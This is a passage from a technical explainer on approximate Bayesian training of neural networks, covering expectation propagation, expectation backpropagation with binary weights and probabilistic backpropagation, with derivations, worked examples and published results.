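To get the made-up measurement for one unit, the algorithm first removes the example's site. It then approximates the other units' combined contribution to the output by a Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, this approximation becomes more accurate as K grows. This leaves a function of a single number, the unit's own pre-activation. The algorithm finds the function's mean and variance by quadrature, which evaluates it at a set of points and takes a weighted sum of the results.

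The tilted distribution of a pre-activation often has two peaks, one at the value implied by the other examples and one at the value that would best explain the current target. A simpler method borrowed from Kalman filtering worked poorly when these values conflicted. Moment matching covers both peaks with one wide Gaussian, so the network may fail to fit an isolated example. With a smaller η, the network fits the training data more closely but overfits more easily, and the authors settled on 0.95. They damped the output weights' sites heavily, with δ = 0.2, and used values of 0.5 to 0.8 for the hidden units when updating them one example at a time.

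They also gave the output weights priors that allow only positive values. Flipping the sign of a unit's output weight and of all its input weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so without this restriction EP could alternate between the two versions.

The priors on the input weights were meant to suppress irrelevant inputs. One was the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian, with a single scale shared by all the input weights. The other, automatic relevance determination (ARD), gives each input its own scale, so that all the weights from an irrelevant input can shrink together. With both priors, EP learned a distribution over the scales along with the weights, whereas earlier methods often picked a single best value. In a simulated problem with two relevant inputs, a competing method that optimised the scales discarded one of those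 inputs, while the EP network with a Laplace prior used both.

The real-data tests compared EP with a network trained by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) and with a Gaussian process. MCMC is the family of sampling methods that includes HMC, and the Gaussian process here corresponds to a network with infinitely many hidden units. The EP and MCMC networks had 10 hidden units, or 30 on the largest data set. The scores are average log-probabilities of unseen targets, so higher is better.

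| Data set (examples, inputs) | EP, Laplace | EP, ARD | MCMC network | Gaussian process, ARD | MCMC time relative to EP, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing (506, 13) | −0.44 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.20 | 111 |
| Concrete (215, 27) | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 103 |
| Crime (1,993, 102) | −0.83 | −0.84 | −0.80 | −0.81 | 20 |
| Kin40k (5,000, 100) | −0.59 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 49 |

MCMC predicted better than EP on all four data sets but took between 20 and 111 times as long. The Gaussian process predicted better than EP on three of the four, and on Housing and Concrete it was also at least as fast. EP was clearly faster only on the two larger sets, where the Gaussian process took about 4 and 32 times as long. The choice of prior mattered most on Kin40k, a simulated robot arm data set with 92 added random inputs, where ARD did far better than the Laplace prior.

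Jylänki and colleagues suggested that EP may have scored lower because it fitted a single Gaussian to two-peaked distributions, or because it converged to a poor fixed point. Some evidence favours the second explanation. On Kin40k without the random inputs, EP gave better results when it started from weights found by ordinary gradient-based training than when it started from its own initial values.

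The method's computation grows only linearly with the number of examples and hidden units, but it is practical only for small data sets. Every example needs its own stored site. On Kin40k, the hidden units' parts of the sites alone take up 5,000 × 30 × 2 = 300,000 numbers, for a network with about 3,000 weights. One pass with sequential updates also changes a 100 × 100 covariance matrix 150,000 times, once for every pair of example and hidden unit, and heavy damping means many passes are needed. The number of inputs limits the method more severely, because the time needed to recompute the covariances grows with the cube of that number. A small image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so each hidden unit would need a covariance matrix with over 300,000 distinct entries. For problems with many inputs, the paper suggests either updating the sites in parallel, which requires more damping, or dropping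 the remaining correlations and using a fully factorised Gaussian.

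## How does expectation backpropagation train a network?

EBP is ADF with a fully factorised posterior. It stores no sites and no correlations between weights, so it can train networks with more than 200,000 inputs. Soudry, Hubara and Meir were more interested in cheap hardware than in measuring uncertainty. If every weight is +1 or −1, a chip can replace most multiplications with additions and subtractions. *Expectation Backpropagation* (2014) cites a chip with binary weights that performs 10¹² operations per second on about one milliwatt.

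Ordinary backpropagation cannot train such a network directly, because a weight with only two possible values cannot change by a small step. Training with real weights and then keeping only their signs usually makes the network much less accurate. On one of Soudry and colleagues' text-classification tasks, this raised the error rate from 13.3 to 26.15 per cent. Learning a distribution over the weights avoids the problem, because the probability that a weight is +1 can change by small amounts.

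### Learning a single layer of binary weights

Researchers had been using this idea for single-layer networks since the 1990s. Solla and Winther (1999), in *Optimal Perceptron Learning*, applied online Bayesian learning to the perceptron, a single neuron whose output is the sign of its pre-activation. For binary weights, they approximated the posterior with a biased binary distribution and updated it after every example. This method outperformed several other online methods.

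Braunstein and Zecchina reached a very similar rule from statistical physics in *Learning by message-passing in networks of discrete synapses* (2006). They studied how many random patterns a perceptron with n binary weights can learn to label correctly. The theoretical limit is about 0.83n, but with the practical algorithms known at the time, the number grew only with the logarithm of n. Braunstein and Zecchina trained networks with up to a million weights using belief propagation, which passes estimates back and forth between weights and patterns. Belief propagation can reach loads above 0.7 bits per weight, according to *Efficient supervised learning in networks with binary synapses* (2007). A simplified version that took one pattern at a time still learned about 0.5n patterns. It kept one number for each weight and added a small correction to it after each pattern, much as EBP does.

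Fabiano Ribeiro and Manfred Opper explained in 2011 that methods of this kind are a special case of EP, with the added assumption that every neuron has many inputs, which makes its pre-activation nearly Gaussian.

Nobody had extended this approach to several layers of trainable weights. Braunstein and Zecchina tested two-layer networks but fixed the output weights at +1. Soudry and Meir (2013), in *Mean Field Bayes Backpropagation*, trained all the layers, but required each hidden neuron to feed only one neuron in the next layer. They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. A network with 2.4 million binary weights had an error rate of 4.68 per cent. A network of the same shape with real-valued weights, trained by backpropagation, had an error rate of 2.14 per cent, which rose to 30.95 per cent when they kept only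 the signs of its weights. A year later, EBP removed the restriction on connections.

### From Bayes' rule to a forward and a backward pass

In the basic version of EBP, every neuron outputs +1 or −1. If v₀ is the input and W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, then

v_l = sign(W_l v_{l−1})

The network contains no noise, so the exact posterior is the prior restricted to the weight settings that correctly classify every example seen so far, as in the Bayes point machine. Checking every setting is infeasible, because d binary weights have 2^d combinations and the smallest network in the text experiments has about 1.4 million weights.

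Soudry and colleagues therefore replace the posterior with a product of separate distributions, one for each weight. After each example, the best choice for each weight is its marginal, which is its own distribution with all the other weights averaged out. (They call the divergence they minimise "reverse", but a product of marginals minimises KL(p ‖ q), the forward direction that ADF uses.) For a single weight W, Bayes' rule becomes

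new P(W) ∝ P(y | x, W) × old P(W)

where P(y | x, W) is the probability of the correct label if this weight has the value W and the others vary according to the current belief.

Computing this probability exactly would still mean summing over every combination of the other weights. The central limit theorem provides a shortcut. Take a neuron with K inputs v_r and divide its pre-activation by √K, which does not affect the sign. The result is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is approximately Gaussian, with mean and variance

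μ = (1/√K) Σ E[W_r] E[v_r]

σ² = (1/K) Σ ( E[W_r²] E[v_r²] − E[W_r]² E[v_r]² )

The neuron then outputs +1 with probability Φ(μ/σ), so its mean output is

E[v] = 2Φ(μ/σ) − 1

These means are all that the next layer needs, because the square of a ±1 output is always 1.

Neurons in the same layer can still be correlated, because they may receive the same uncertain signals from the layer below. EBP ignores these correlations and keeps only one variance per neuron, so each layer's covariance matrix is diagonal. Ignoring the correlations has no effect in a network with one hidden layer and one output, because the inputs are known exactly and the factorised posterior makes the hidden neurons independent. The main text experiments used a network of this kind.

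One more approximation makes the algorithm fast. A separate forward calculation for every weight would take time proportional to the square of the number of weights. But when K is large, a single weight has little effect on μ, so a first-order Taylor expansion is enough:

log P(y | x, W) ≈ constant + W Δ E[v]/√K, where Δ = ∂log P(y)/∂μ

Here v is the signal that the weight multiplies, and μ and Δ are those of the neuron that receives the signal. P(y) is ADF's normaliser Z, so EBP, like ADF, uses derivatives of log Z to learn, and it computes all of them in one backward pass.

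For each example, the algorithm does the following:

1. In a forward pass, compute μ, σ² and E[v] for every neuron, layer by layer.
2. At the output, compute Δ = y N(0; μ, σ²)/Φ(yμ/σ), where y is the correct label.
3. In a backward pass, compute Δ for each hidden neuron as 2N(0; μ, σ²) × Σ E[W_j] Δ_j/√K. The sum runs over the neurons j that it feeds, and K is the number of inputs each of those has.
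4. For every weight, add W Δ E[v]/√K to log P(W) and renormalise.

The computation grows linearly with the number of weights, as in ordinary backpropagation. The correction to the weights is larger when the label was less probable under the network's prediction. With σ = 1 and a label of +1, the output's Δ is 0.055 for a confident correct prediction (μ = 2), 0.80 for an undecided one (μ = 0), and 2.37 for a confident mistake (μ = −2).

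### Binary weights and real weights

For a binary weight, one number h is enough to describe the distribution:

P(W) = e^{hW}/(e^h + e^{−h}), with mean tanh(h)

new h = h + Δ E[v]/√K

For a single layer, this is the same as Braunstein and Zecchina's rule for one pattern at a time, except that their version leaves the weight being updated out of the sums for μ and σ².

A small change in h changes the weight's mean m by 1 − m² times as much. This factor is the variance of a ±1 variable with mean m, so the variance acts as a learning rate, as in ADF, although EBP does not store it separately.

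With real weights, this learning rate never changes. If the current belief about a weight is N(m, s), adding a linear term cW to its log-density gives

−(W − m)²/(2s) + cW = −(W − m − sc)²/(2s) + constant

The result is N(m + sc, s). The variance s is unchanged, so the real-weight version of EBP updates only the means. ADF's variance update uses the curvature of log Z, which the first-order expansion discards. Every weight keeps its prior variance however much data the network sees, so the variances don't show which weights the data have determined. PBP later restored the variance update.

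Soudry and colleagues show that EBP with real weights matches ordinary backpropagation with a learning rate of 1, the nonlinear function 2Φ(x) − 1 and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. EBP differs only in dividing each neuron's pre-activation by its standard deviation, which makes learning insensitive to the scale of the inputs.

EBP has no learning rate to tune, but it needs a prior, and an even prior fails if the network has a hidden layer. If every weight has mean zero, each hidden neuron has a mean output of zero and a Δ of zero, so no example changes any weight between neurons. Soudry and Meir had noticed this problem in their earlier algorithm and started each weight with a random preference for one of its two values, which also breaks the symmetry between interchangeable hidden neurons.

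### A neuron with three weights

An even prior does work for a single neuron. Suppose it has three ±1 weights, the inputs are +1, +1 and −1, and the label is +1. All the means start at zero, so μ = 0, and each input contributes 1/3 to the variance, so σ² = 1. The update is

Δ = 0.3989/0.5 = 0.798

h = ±0.798/√3 = ±0.461

new mean = tanh(±0.461) = ±0.43

The first two weights move towards +1 and the third towards −1.

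There are only eight combinations of weights, so we can also list them all. Four give the label +1: the one in which every weight has the same sign as its input, and the three in which exactly one weight has the opposite sign. Each weight matches its input's sign in three of these four, so the exact means are ±0.5.

EBP's error comes mostly from the Taylor expansion. Using the Gaussian approximation without the expansion, and calculating separately for W = +1 and W = −1, would give means of ±0.52. The error shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. For a neuron with 101 inputs of ±1, the exact means after one example are ±0.0796, and EBP gives ±0.0792.

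Factorising the posterior discards the dependence between the weights, and more accurate means would not recover it. Every combination of weights in the exact posterior classifies the example correctly, but three independent weights with the exact means of ±0.5 would do so with a probability of only 0.84. With EBP's means, the probability is 0.80.

Like ADF, EBP treats a repeated example as new evidence. Training on the same example again moves EBP's means to ±0.60, although the exact posterior means stay at ±0.5.

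### Two outputs and eight text tasks

A trained EBP network can classify new inputs in two ways. The deterministic method, EBP-D, sets each weight to its most probable value, which for a binary weight is the sign of h. This gives a single network that a simple chip could run. The probabilistic method, EBP-P, repeats the forward pass with the learned distributions and takes the sign of the mean output, which approximates the Bayesian average over all possible networks.

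Soudry and colleagues compared both outputs with other methods on eight tasks that involved sorting documents into two classes. The documents were news stories, newsgroup posts, emails and Amazon reviews. Each task had 1,943 to 3,880 documents and 11,463 to 238,739 features, most of them zero for any one document. The network had one input per feature, 120 hidden neurons and one output.

The two comparison methods were AROW, an online linear classifier with the best published results on these data, and backpropagation on a network of the same shape. Every method went through the training data three times. The experiments used 8-fold cross-validation, which holds out each eighth of the documents in turn for testing. The table gives error rates in per cent. "Clipped" is the backpropagation network with its weights reduced to their signs.

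| Task | Binary EBP-P | Binary EBP-D | Real EBP-P | Real EBP-D | AROW | Backpropagation | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters I6 | 9.95 | 21.7 | 11.35 | 14.5 | 11.72 | 13.3 | 26.15 |
| Reuters I8 | 16.4 | 23.15 | 15.25 | 15.65 | 15.27 | 18.2 | 26.4 |
| Spam d0 | 0.76 | 7.93 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 7.97 |
| Spam d1 | 0.96 | 3.85 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.36 | 7.33 |
| Newsgroups, computing or hardware | 4.44 | 7.54 | 4.96 | 5.06 | 5.79 | 7.02 | 13.07 |
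| Newsgroups, electronics or medicine | 2.08 | 6.0 | 3.15 | 3.36 | 2.74 | 3.96 | 14.23 |
| Amazon books | 2.01 | 2.45 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.24 | 2.96 | 3.81 |
| Amazon DVDs | 2.27 | 5.72 | 2.14 | 2.06 | 2.63 | 2.94 | 5.15 |

The averaged binary network had a lower error rate than backpropagation on all eight tasks and a lower one than AROW on seven. The binary and real-weight versions each had a higher error rate than AROW on one task, so Soudry and colleagues' statement that EBP-P did better than AROW on every data set is true only if one may choose between the versions for each task. On Reuters I8, the real-weight version's error rate was lower than AROW's by less than one document in 2,000.

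Each error rate is the lowest from any of the three passes, so it slightly overstates how well the method performed. The results for AROW and backpropagation also use the best parameter setting, an advantage that EBP did not have. EBP's running time was similar to backpropagation's with real weights and about twice as long with binary weights.

### The referees' objections

The machine learning conference NIPS published the referees' reports on *Expectation Backpropagation*. One referee called the paper's comparison with backpropagation unfair, and considered three passes over about 2,000 examples at a constant learning rate far from the state of the art.

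The authors replied that no method had improved after the third pass. They had included plain backpropagation only as a "sanity check" and considered AROW the main comparison. They also noted that momentum, a common refinement of backpropagation, combines information from two examples, whereas they had derived EBP for one example at a time. These reasons explain their choice but do not show how EBP would compare with well-tuned backpropagation. The comparison with AROW is stronger evidence, although AROW is a linear method.

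Another referee objected that the single binary network, which suits cheap hardware, performed poorly, and the published results support this. EBP-D with binary weights had a higher error rate than ordinary backpropagation on seven of the eight tasks, and on the first spam task its error was ten times that of EBP-P. But EBP-P works with real-valued means and variances, so the referee argued that it needs at least as much computation as an ordinary network.

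The authors answered that a chip could approximate EBP-P by drawing several binary networks from the learned distribution and averaging their outputs. In their tests, 4 to 64 networks were enough for a similar error rate. They expected binary hardware to be about 1,000 times faster and 100,000 times more energy-efficient, so even 64 networks would leave a large advantage. This is a good answer if those estimates hold, but they did not run the networks on such a chip.

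The authors were surprised that binary weights did so well, and a referee also suggested a reason. In text classification, a word's presence often matters more than its frequency, and a network of binary weights and threshold neurons may suit such data. The authors found this convincing and added it to the paper. They also reported that the methods ranked the same in a network with one more layer.

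### Handwritten digits

Cheng, Soudry and colleagues (2015) were the first to test EBP on images, in *Training Binary Multilayer Neural Networks for Image Classification Using Expectation Backpropagation*. They trained networks on MNIST with 120 passes through the data. Their lowest error rates were 2.12 per cent with binary weights and 1.66 per cent with real weights. Both results used two hidden layers, averaged outputs and dropout, which removes neurons at random during training to reduce overfitting.

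The single binary network became much worse as the hidden layers grew, unless the researchers used dropout. The table shows its error rates in per cent:

| Neurons in each of two hidden layers | Averaged, no dropout | Single, no dropout | Averaged, dropout | Single, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.63 | 5.20 | 2.93 | 3.97 |
| 400 | 2.61 | 5.91 | 2.39 | 3.18 |
| 600 | 2.37 | 13.51 | 2.12 | 2.89 |
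| 800 | 2.37 | 27.06 | 2.12 | 2.68 |

Soudry and Meir had pointed out that the two outputs must agree once every weight is certain, so the gap between them roughly indicates how uncertain the weights are. By this measure, many weights in the widest network were still uncertain after 120 passes, and choosing the more probable sign for each one discarded much of the information in the learned distribution.

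Real weights gave a lower error rate than binary weights in every network Cheng and colleagues tried. This fits the referee's suggestion that text is unusually well suited to binary weights, since the grey levels of an image carry more information than the presence or absence of a word.

Cheng and colleagues describe EBP's results as comparable to those of backpropagation. On a network with 800 hidden neurons, plain backpropagation had an error rate of 2.13 per cent and real-weight EBP had one of 2.20 per cent. With penalties on large weights and a better starting point, backpropagation reached 1.65 per cent using a single layer of 500 hidden neurons. EBP needed dropout and two layers of 800 to match that. EBP had no learning rate to tune, but on this task it was no more accurate than well-configured backpropagation.

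### From EBP to binarized networks

EBP produces a binary network only at the end of training. Until then it works with real-valued means and variances, so it saves no computation while learning. *BinaryConnect* (Courbariaux, Bengio and David, 2015), introduced a year after EBP, uses binary weights during training. It keeps a real number w between −1 and 1 for each weight, but the forward and backward passes use only a binary version. This is either the sign of w or a random choice that gives +1 with probability (w + 1)/2. Gradient descent then updates w itself.

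A single binary network trained this way had an error rate of 1.29 per cent on MNIST. BinaryConnect also worked on convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition, which apply the same small set of weights across a whole image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 9.90 per cent, compared with 10.64 per cent for the same network with real weights and no added regularisation.

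Published accounts differ on how BinaryConnect relates to EBP. Hubara, Soudry and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, write that BinaryConnect extended the probabilistic idea behind EBP. Hubara and Soudry had also written the EBP paper with a third researcher. *BinaryConnect* describes the approaches as "quite different", although it acknowledges that both keep a real number for each binary weight. In both methods that number can set the probability that the weight is +1. But BinaryConnect follows the gradient of an ordinary loss with a learning rate, carries no variances through the network and does not try to approximate a posterior.

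The two groups then worked together on a second paper titled *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016), in which they made both the weights and the neurons' outputs binary during training. The slope of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so they replaced it in the backward pass with 1 for pre-activations between −1 and 1, and with 0 elsewhere. Their best MNIST error rate was 0.96 per cent, compared with about 2.2 per cent for EBP. Their network was much larger, with three hidden layers of 4,096 neurons, and they trained it for 1,000 passes, so the difference does not come from the training rule alone.

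Other researchers kept EBP's distribution over binary weights but trained it by gradient descent. In *On the role of synaptic stochasticity in training low-precision neural networks*, Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues (2017) trained a network with three hidden layers and binary weights and neurons, which had an error rate of about 1.7 per cent on MNIST. Shayer, Levi and Fetaya (2017), in *Learning Discrete Weights Using the Local Reparameterization Trick*, call EBP the closest work to theirs conceptually. They use the same Gaussian approximation for each pre-activation, but draw a random value from it instead of passing its mean and variance on to the next layer. With this change they trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on more than a million photographs, a far larger task than any Soudry and colleagues had tested EBP on.

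## How does probabilistic backpropagation learn variances as well as means?

EBP with real weights changes each weight's mean but leaves its variance at the prior value. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, went back to the full pair of ADF updates for a weight's mean m and variance v:

new m = m + v (∂log Z/∂m)

new v = v − v² [ (∂log Z/∂m)² − 2 ∂log Z/∂v ]

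PBP applies this pair of updates to every weight after every example. The difficulty is computing Z for a whole network, and two derivatives of Z for each weight, with roughly as much computation as ordinary backpropagation.

### The model

PBP is a method for regression. Each target is the output of a network of rectified linear units plus Gaussian noise, and each weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero:

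y = f(x; w) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, 1/γ) and w ~ N(0, 1/λ)

The noise precision γ and the weight precision λ are inverse variances. In ordinary training, the counterpart to λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, which the user has to tune. PBP treats both precisions as unknowns and gives each a gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers with shape α, rate β, mean α/β and variance α/β².

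Hernández-Lobato and Adams set α = β = 6 for both. This prior carries as much information as 12 earlier observations with a variance of 1, so a few hundred real examples outweigh it. They also rescale the inputs and targets to unit variance, so PBP's initial noise estimate is about as large as the whole spread of the targets.

The approximate posterior is a factorised Gaussian over the weights, times one gamma distribution for γ and one for λ. For the network with 601 weights, the posterior has 1,206 parameters.

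### Forward through the layers

Take a neuron with K inputs, counting a constant input of 1 for the offset. Each input z has a mean m_z and a variance v_z, and its weight has a mean m_w and a variance v_w. PBP divides the weighted sum by √K, as EBP does, so that its scale does not depend on the number of inputs. The pre-activation then has

mean m_a = (1/√K) Σ m_w m_z

variance v_a = (1/K) Σ ( m_w² v_z + v_w m_z² + v_w v_z )

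The first term in the variance is the uncertainty of the input, scaled by the weight. The second is the uncertainty of the weight, scaled by the input, and the third is the product of the two uncertainties. In the first layer, only the second term remains because the inputs are known exactly. EBP's variance formula is the same sum in a more compact form.

PBP also makes the same two assumptions as EBP, that each pre-activation is Gaussian and that neurons in the same layer are independent. What differs is the nonlinear function. A rectified linear unit turns all the probability below zero into a spike at exactly zero and leaves the rest as a truncated Gaussian. To get the mean of this mixture, write the pre-activation as m_a + √v_a e, where e is a standard Gaussian variable, and let r = m_a/√v_a. The unit is active when e is above −r, so

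E[z] = ∫ (m_a + √v_a e) φ(e) de, from −r to infinity

where φ from here on is the standard normal density. The integral of φ(e) over this range is Φ(r), and the integral of e φ(e) is φ(r). The same substitution gives the second moment:

**E[z] = m_a Φ(r) + √v_a φ(r)**

**E[z²] = (m_a² + v_a) Φ(r) + m_a √v_a φ(r)**

The variance is E[z²] − E[z]². *Assumed Density Filtering Methods For Learning Bayesian Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Delle Fave and Yedidia, 2016) gives this form, which is easier to read than the equivalent formulas in the PBP paper. A pre-activation of N(2, 1) goes through almost unchanged, with a mean of 2.01 and a variance of 0.96. A pre-activation of N(−2, 1) comes out with a mean of 0.008 and a variance of 0.006.

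PBP then replaces the mixture with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, and repeats the calculation for the next layer. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes a probabilistic forward pass for small devices that works the same way. It carries either the variance or the second moment from one layer to the next, which avoids converting between them.

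### From the output to Z

The last layer has no rectifier, so the forward pass ends with a Gaussian for the network's output, with mean m_out and variance v_out. If the noise precision γ were known, Z would be a Gaussian density with variance 1/γ + v_out. But γ has a gamma distribution, and averaging Gaussian noise over it gives a heavier-tailed Student's t distribution. Z is then the integral of this Student's t against the output Gaussian, which has no closed form.

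At this point PBP replaces the Student's t with a Gaussian of the same variance, β/(α − 1), which gives

**Z ≈ N( y; m_out, β/(α − 1) + v_out )**

The Gaussian approximation is least accurate at the start of training. With α = β = 6, the Student's t has 12 degrees of freedom and the matching Gaussian has a variance of 1.2. The Gaussian's density is about 7 per cent too low at the centre and too low by a factor of 3.4 four units away, so PBP greatly underestimates the probability of early outliers. As PBP's uncertainty about the noise level falls, α grows and the two distributions converge. Hernández-Lobato and Adams measured the resulting error in log Z on a housing data set and found it very small over the last 100 updates.

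Amirkhanian and Huber (2025), in *From Overfitting to Reliability*, give the weights and pre-activations Student's t distributions instead of Gaussians, and derive the exact mean and variance of a rectified Student's t. They still have to approximate when they update the weights, because the product of two Student's t densities is not itself a Student's t density.

### Back through the layers

Ordinary backpropagation sends one number back to each neuron, the derivative of the loss with respect to its pre-activation. PBP sends two, the derivatives of log Z with respect to the mean and the variance of the pre-activation. At the output, with S for the total variance in Z, they are

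δm = (y − m_out)/S

δv = ½ (δm² − 1/S)

δv is positive when the squared error is larger than S and negative when it is smaller. A positive δv means log Z would rise with a larger output variance.

For a weight that carries the signal z into a neuron, the chain rule gives

∂log Z/∂m_w = δm m_z/√K + 2 δv m_w v_z/K

∂log Z/∂v_w = δv (m_z² + v_z)/K

The first term of the first line is the usual backpropagation rule, with the average signal in place of the signal. The second term appears because a larger weight also amplifies the uncertainty in its input. EBP has no such term because it differentiates only with respect to the pre-activation's mean.

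To reach the layer below, PBP first finds the derivatives with respect to a hidden neuron's output, summing over all the neurons it feeds:

D_m = Σ ( δm m_w/√K + 2 δv m_z v_w/K )

D_v = Σ δv (m_w² + v_w)/K

It then passes them back through the rectifier to get that neuron's own pair:

δm = Φ(r) D_m + 2 m_z Φ(−r) D_v

δv = [ φ(r)/(2√v_a) ] D_m + [ Φ(r) − m_z φ(r)/√v_a ] D_v

Here Φ(r), the probability that the neuron is active, replaces the rectifier's usual slope of 0 or 1. Averaging over a Gaussian smooths out the kink where that slope jumps. Ghosh and colleagues point out that it also smooths functions whose values jump, such as the sign function in EBP.

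Automatic differentiation software can produce these derivatives from the forward pass, so nobody has to code them by hand. Hand-written code can still be worthwhile, as Hernández-Lobato and Adams found their C version about five times faster than the one in Theano, an early automatic differentiation library.

### One step in numbers

This example uses a network with one hidden neuron and one output, without the offsets or the scaling by √K. The hidden neuron's pre-activation is N(0, 1), the belief about the output weight is N(1, 0.5), the noise variance is 0.1 and the target is 1.

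1. The rectified output has a mean of φ(0) = 0.399. Its second moment is 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.
2. The network's output has a mean of 1 × 0.399 = 0.399 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.5 × 0.399² + 0.5 × 0.341 = 0.591.
3. Adding the noise gives S = 0.691. The target is 0.601 above the predicted mean, so δm = 0.870 and δv = −0.345.
4. The derivative of log Z with respect to the weight's mean is 0.870 × 0.399 − 2 × 0.345 × 0.341 = 0.112. With respect to its variance it is −0.345 × 0.5 = −0.173.
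5. The new mean is 1 + 0.5 × 0.112 = 1.056, and the new variance is 0.5 − 0.25 × (0.112² + 2 × 0.173) = 0.411 (from unrounded values).

In step 4, the first term alone is 0.347, which pushes the weight up because the network's prediction was too low. The second term cancels about two thirds of that push, because the error was within the network's predicted range and a larger weight would have made the output more uncertain. The variance has also fallen by 18 per cent. Since the variance is the step size for the mean, the same derivative would now move the mean 18 per cent less.

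The hidden neuron's incoming weights change in the same sweep. The formulas for the layer below give the neuron δm = 0.160 and δv = −0.030. If its pre-activation is a single weight times an input of 1, and the belief about that weight is N(0, 1), the belief becomes N(0.160, 0.914). PBP computes all these derivatives from the beliefs held before the example, then updates every weight at once.

For a network this small, numerical integration gives the exact answer, and PBP's result is not close to it. The output weight's exact mean and variance are about 1.18 and 0.27, and the incoming weight's exact mean is about 0.84, whereas PBP gives 0.16. Before the example, the hidden neuron had an even chance of being inactive. A target of 1 almost rules that out, because if the neuron were inactive, the target would be all noise. PBP does not capture this because its Gaussian approximation merges the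 spike at zero, which represents the inactive case, with the rest of the distribution. The approximation is particularly bad with one hidden neuron, since a sum over many neurons is closer to Gaussian.

One remedy is to keep the spike as a separate part of the approximation. *Spike-and-Slab Probabilistic Backpropagation* did this, but the better approximation did not improve performance.

### Learning the noise level and the prior

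The gamma distributions need an update of their own. Multiplying a gamma density by γ raises its shape by one, apart from a constant:

γ Gam(γ; α, β) = (α/β) Gam(γ; α + 1, β)

The average of γ after an example is therefore (α/β) Z₁/Z, where Z₁ is the normaliser recomputed with α + 1 in place of α. With Z₂ for α + 2, the average of γ² is α(α + 1)Z₂/(β²Z). The gamma distribution with the same mean and variance has

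new α = [ (Z Z₂/Z₁²)(α + 1)/α − 1 ]⁻¹

new β = [ (Z₂/Z₁)(α + 1)/β − (Z₁/Z) α/β ]⁻¹

So PBP gets the update from three evaluations of a formula it already has. The update is moment matching in the usual sense, but it does not quite minimise the forward KL divergence. For a gamma distribution, minimising that divergence would require matching the averages of γ and log γ, and the equations for this have no closed-form solution.

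Suppose, for example, that α = β = 6 and that the network's output is certain but misses the target by 2. The exact posterior for γ is a gamma distribution with α = 6.5 and β = 8, so the expected precision falls from 1 to 0.81. PBP's formulas give α = 6.65 and β = 8.47, for an expected precision of 0.78. PBP's value is lower because it replaces the Student's t with a Gaussian, under which a miss of this size is stronger evidence of low precision.

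The same formulas update λ, but the evidence comes from the weights. Each weight's prior factor, N(w; 0, 1/λ), depends on both w and λ. Averaging over λ gives another Student's t, which PBP again replaces with a Gaussian with variance β/(α − 1). If most weights are small, λ rises and the prior pulls all of them more strongly towards zero.

### EP for the prior, ADF for the data

PBP starts with a flat approximation to the posterior and multiplies in the posterior's factors one by one. It starts with the gamma priors, which need no approximation. It then adds the prior factors for the weights, which leave each weight with a mean of 0 and a variance of 6/5 = 1.2, and finally the training examples.

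Unlike the gamma priors, the weights' prior factors need to be updated during training. PBP first processes them when the belief about every weight is still centred on zero, before the data have shown how large the weights need to be. It therefore stores a site for each weight's prior factor and runs one full round of EP on these sites after every pass through the data, so that the prior adapts as the weights grow or shrink.

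PBP does not store a site for each training example, because each site would need a mean and a variance for every weight in the network. The largest data set in the PBP paper has about 464,000 training examples, and its network has 9,201 weights, so the sites would require about 8.5 billion numbers. The prior's sites need four numbers per weight, or fewer than 37,000 in all.

PBP uses plain ADF for the data. It goes through the examples several times without removing their earlier contributions, and its inventors acknowledge that this can make the variances too small. PBP uses expectation propagation only for the prior, although many papers call it an expectation propagation method.

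Unlike the EP method of Jylänki and colleagues, PBP needs no quadrature and processes each example in one step instead of splitting it into parts. Hernández-Lobato and Adams expected the single step to be more accurate.

### Starting values and safeguards

Like EBP, PBP needs unequal starting means if the network has a hidden layer, so it adds a small random number to each mean after processing the weights' priors for the first time. The numbers come from a Gaussian with variance 1/(V + 1), where V is the number of neurons in the layer the weight feeds. For a hidden layer of 50 neurons, the typical shift is 0.14.

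These shifts resemble the random starting weights of ordinary training, and they push PBP towards one of the posterior's many equivalent peaks.

A second safeguard deals with negative variances. If Z were exact, the variance update would always give a positive number, because the result would be the variance of a real distribution. PBP only approximates Z, so a very surprising target can make the result negative. In the one-neuron network above, if the belief about the output weight had been N(3, 1) and the target −5, the formula would give a new variance of about −1.6. When this happens, PBP keeps that weight's old mean and variance and updates the other weights as usual. The inventors say that this is rare, but when it occurs, an example that may have been informative has no effect on that weight's distribution.

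The remaining safeguard concerns rounding. The PBP paper's version of the rectifier formulas uses the ratio φ(r)/Φ(r). When a neuron is almost certainly inactive, φ(r) and Φ(r) are so small that a computer may round both to zero. For r below −30, PBP therefore replaces the ratio with the approximation −r − 1/r + 2/r³, which is about 30.03 at r = −30.

bensemble's *Probabilistic Backpropagation*, the documentation of a PBP implementation for PyTorch, still sets all four gamma parameters to 6 by default and adds a limit on the size of each step. It also gives "Bayes by Backprop" as another name for the method, but that is the name of a different algorithm, which fits a distribution over the weights by VI with random sampling.

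### What PBP changed

EBP handles only binary labels, whereas PBP was built for real-valued targets. This is the least fundamental of the differences, because the type of target affects only the last step of the forward pass. For a label of +1 or −1, Ghosh and colleagues replaced PBP's Gaussian formula with

Z ≈ Φ( y m_out/√(1 + v_out) )

which is the formula from the one-weight classifier, with the network's output in place of the weight. They also went the other way and gave EBP rectified linear units and real-valued targets.

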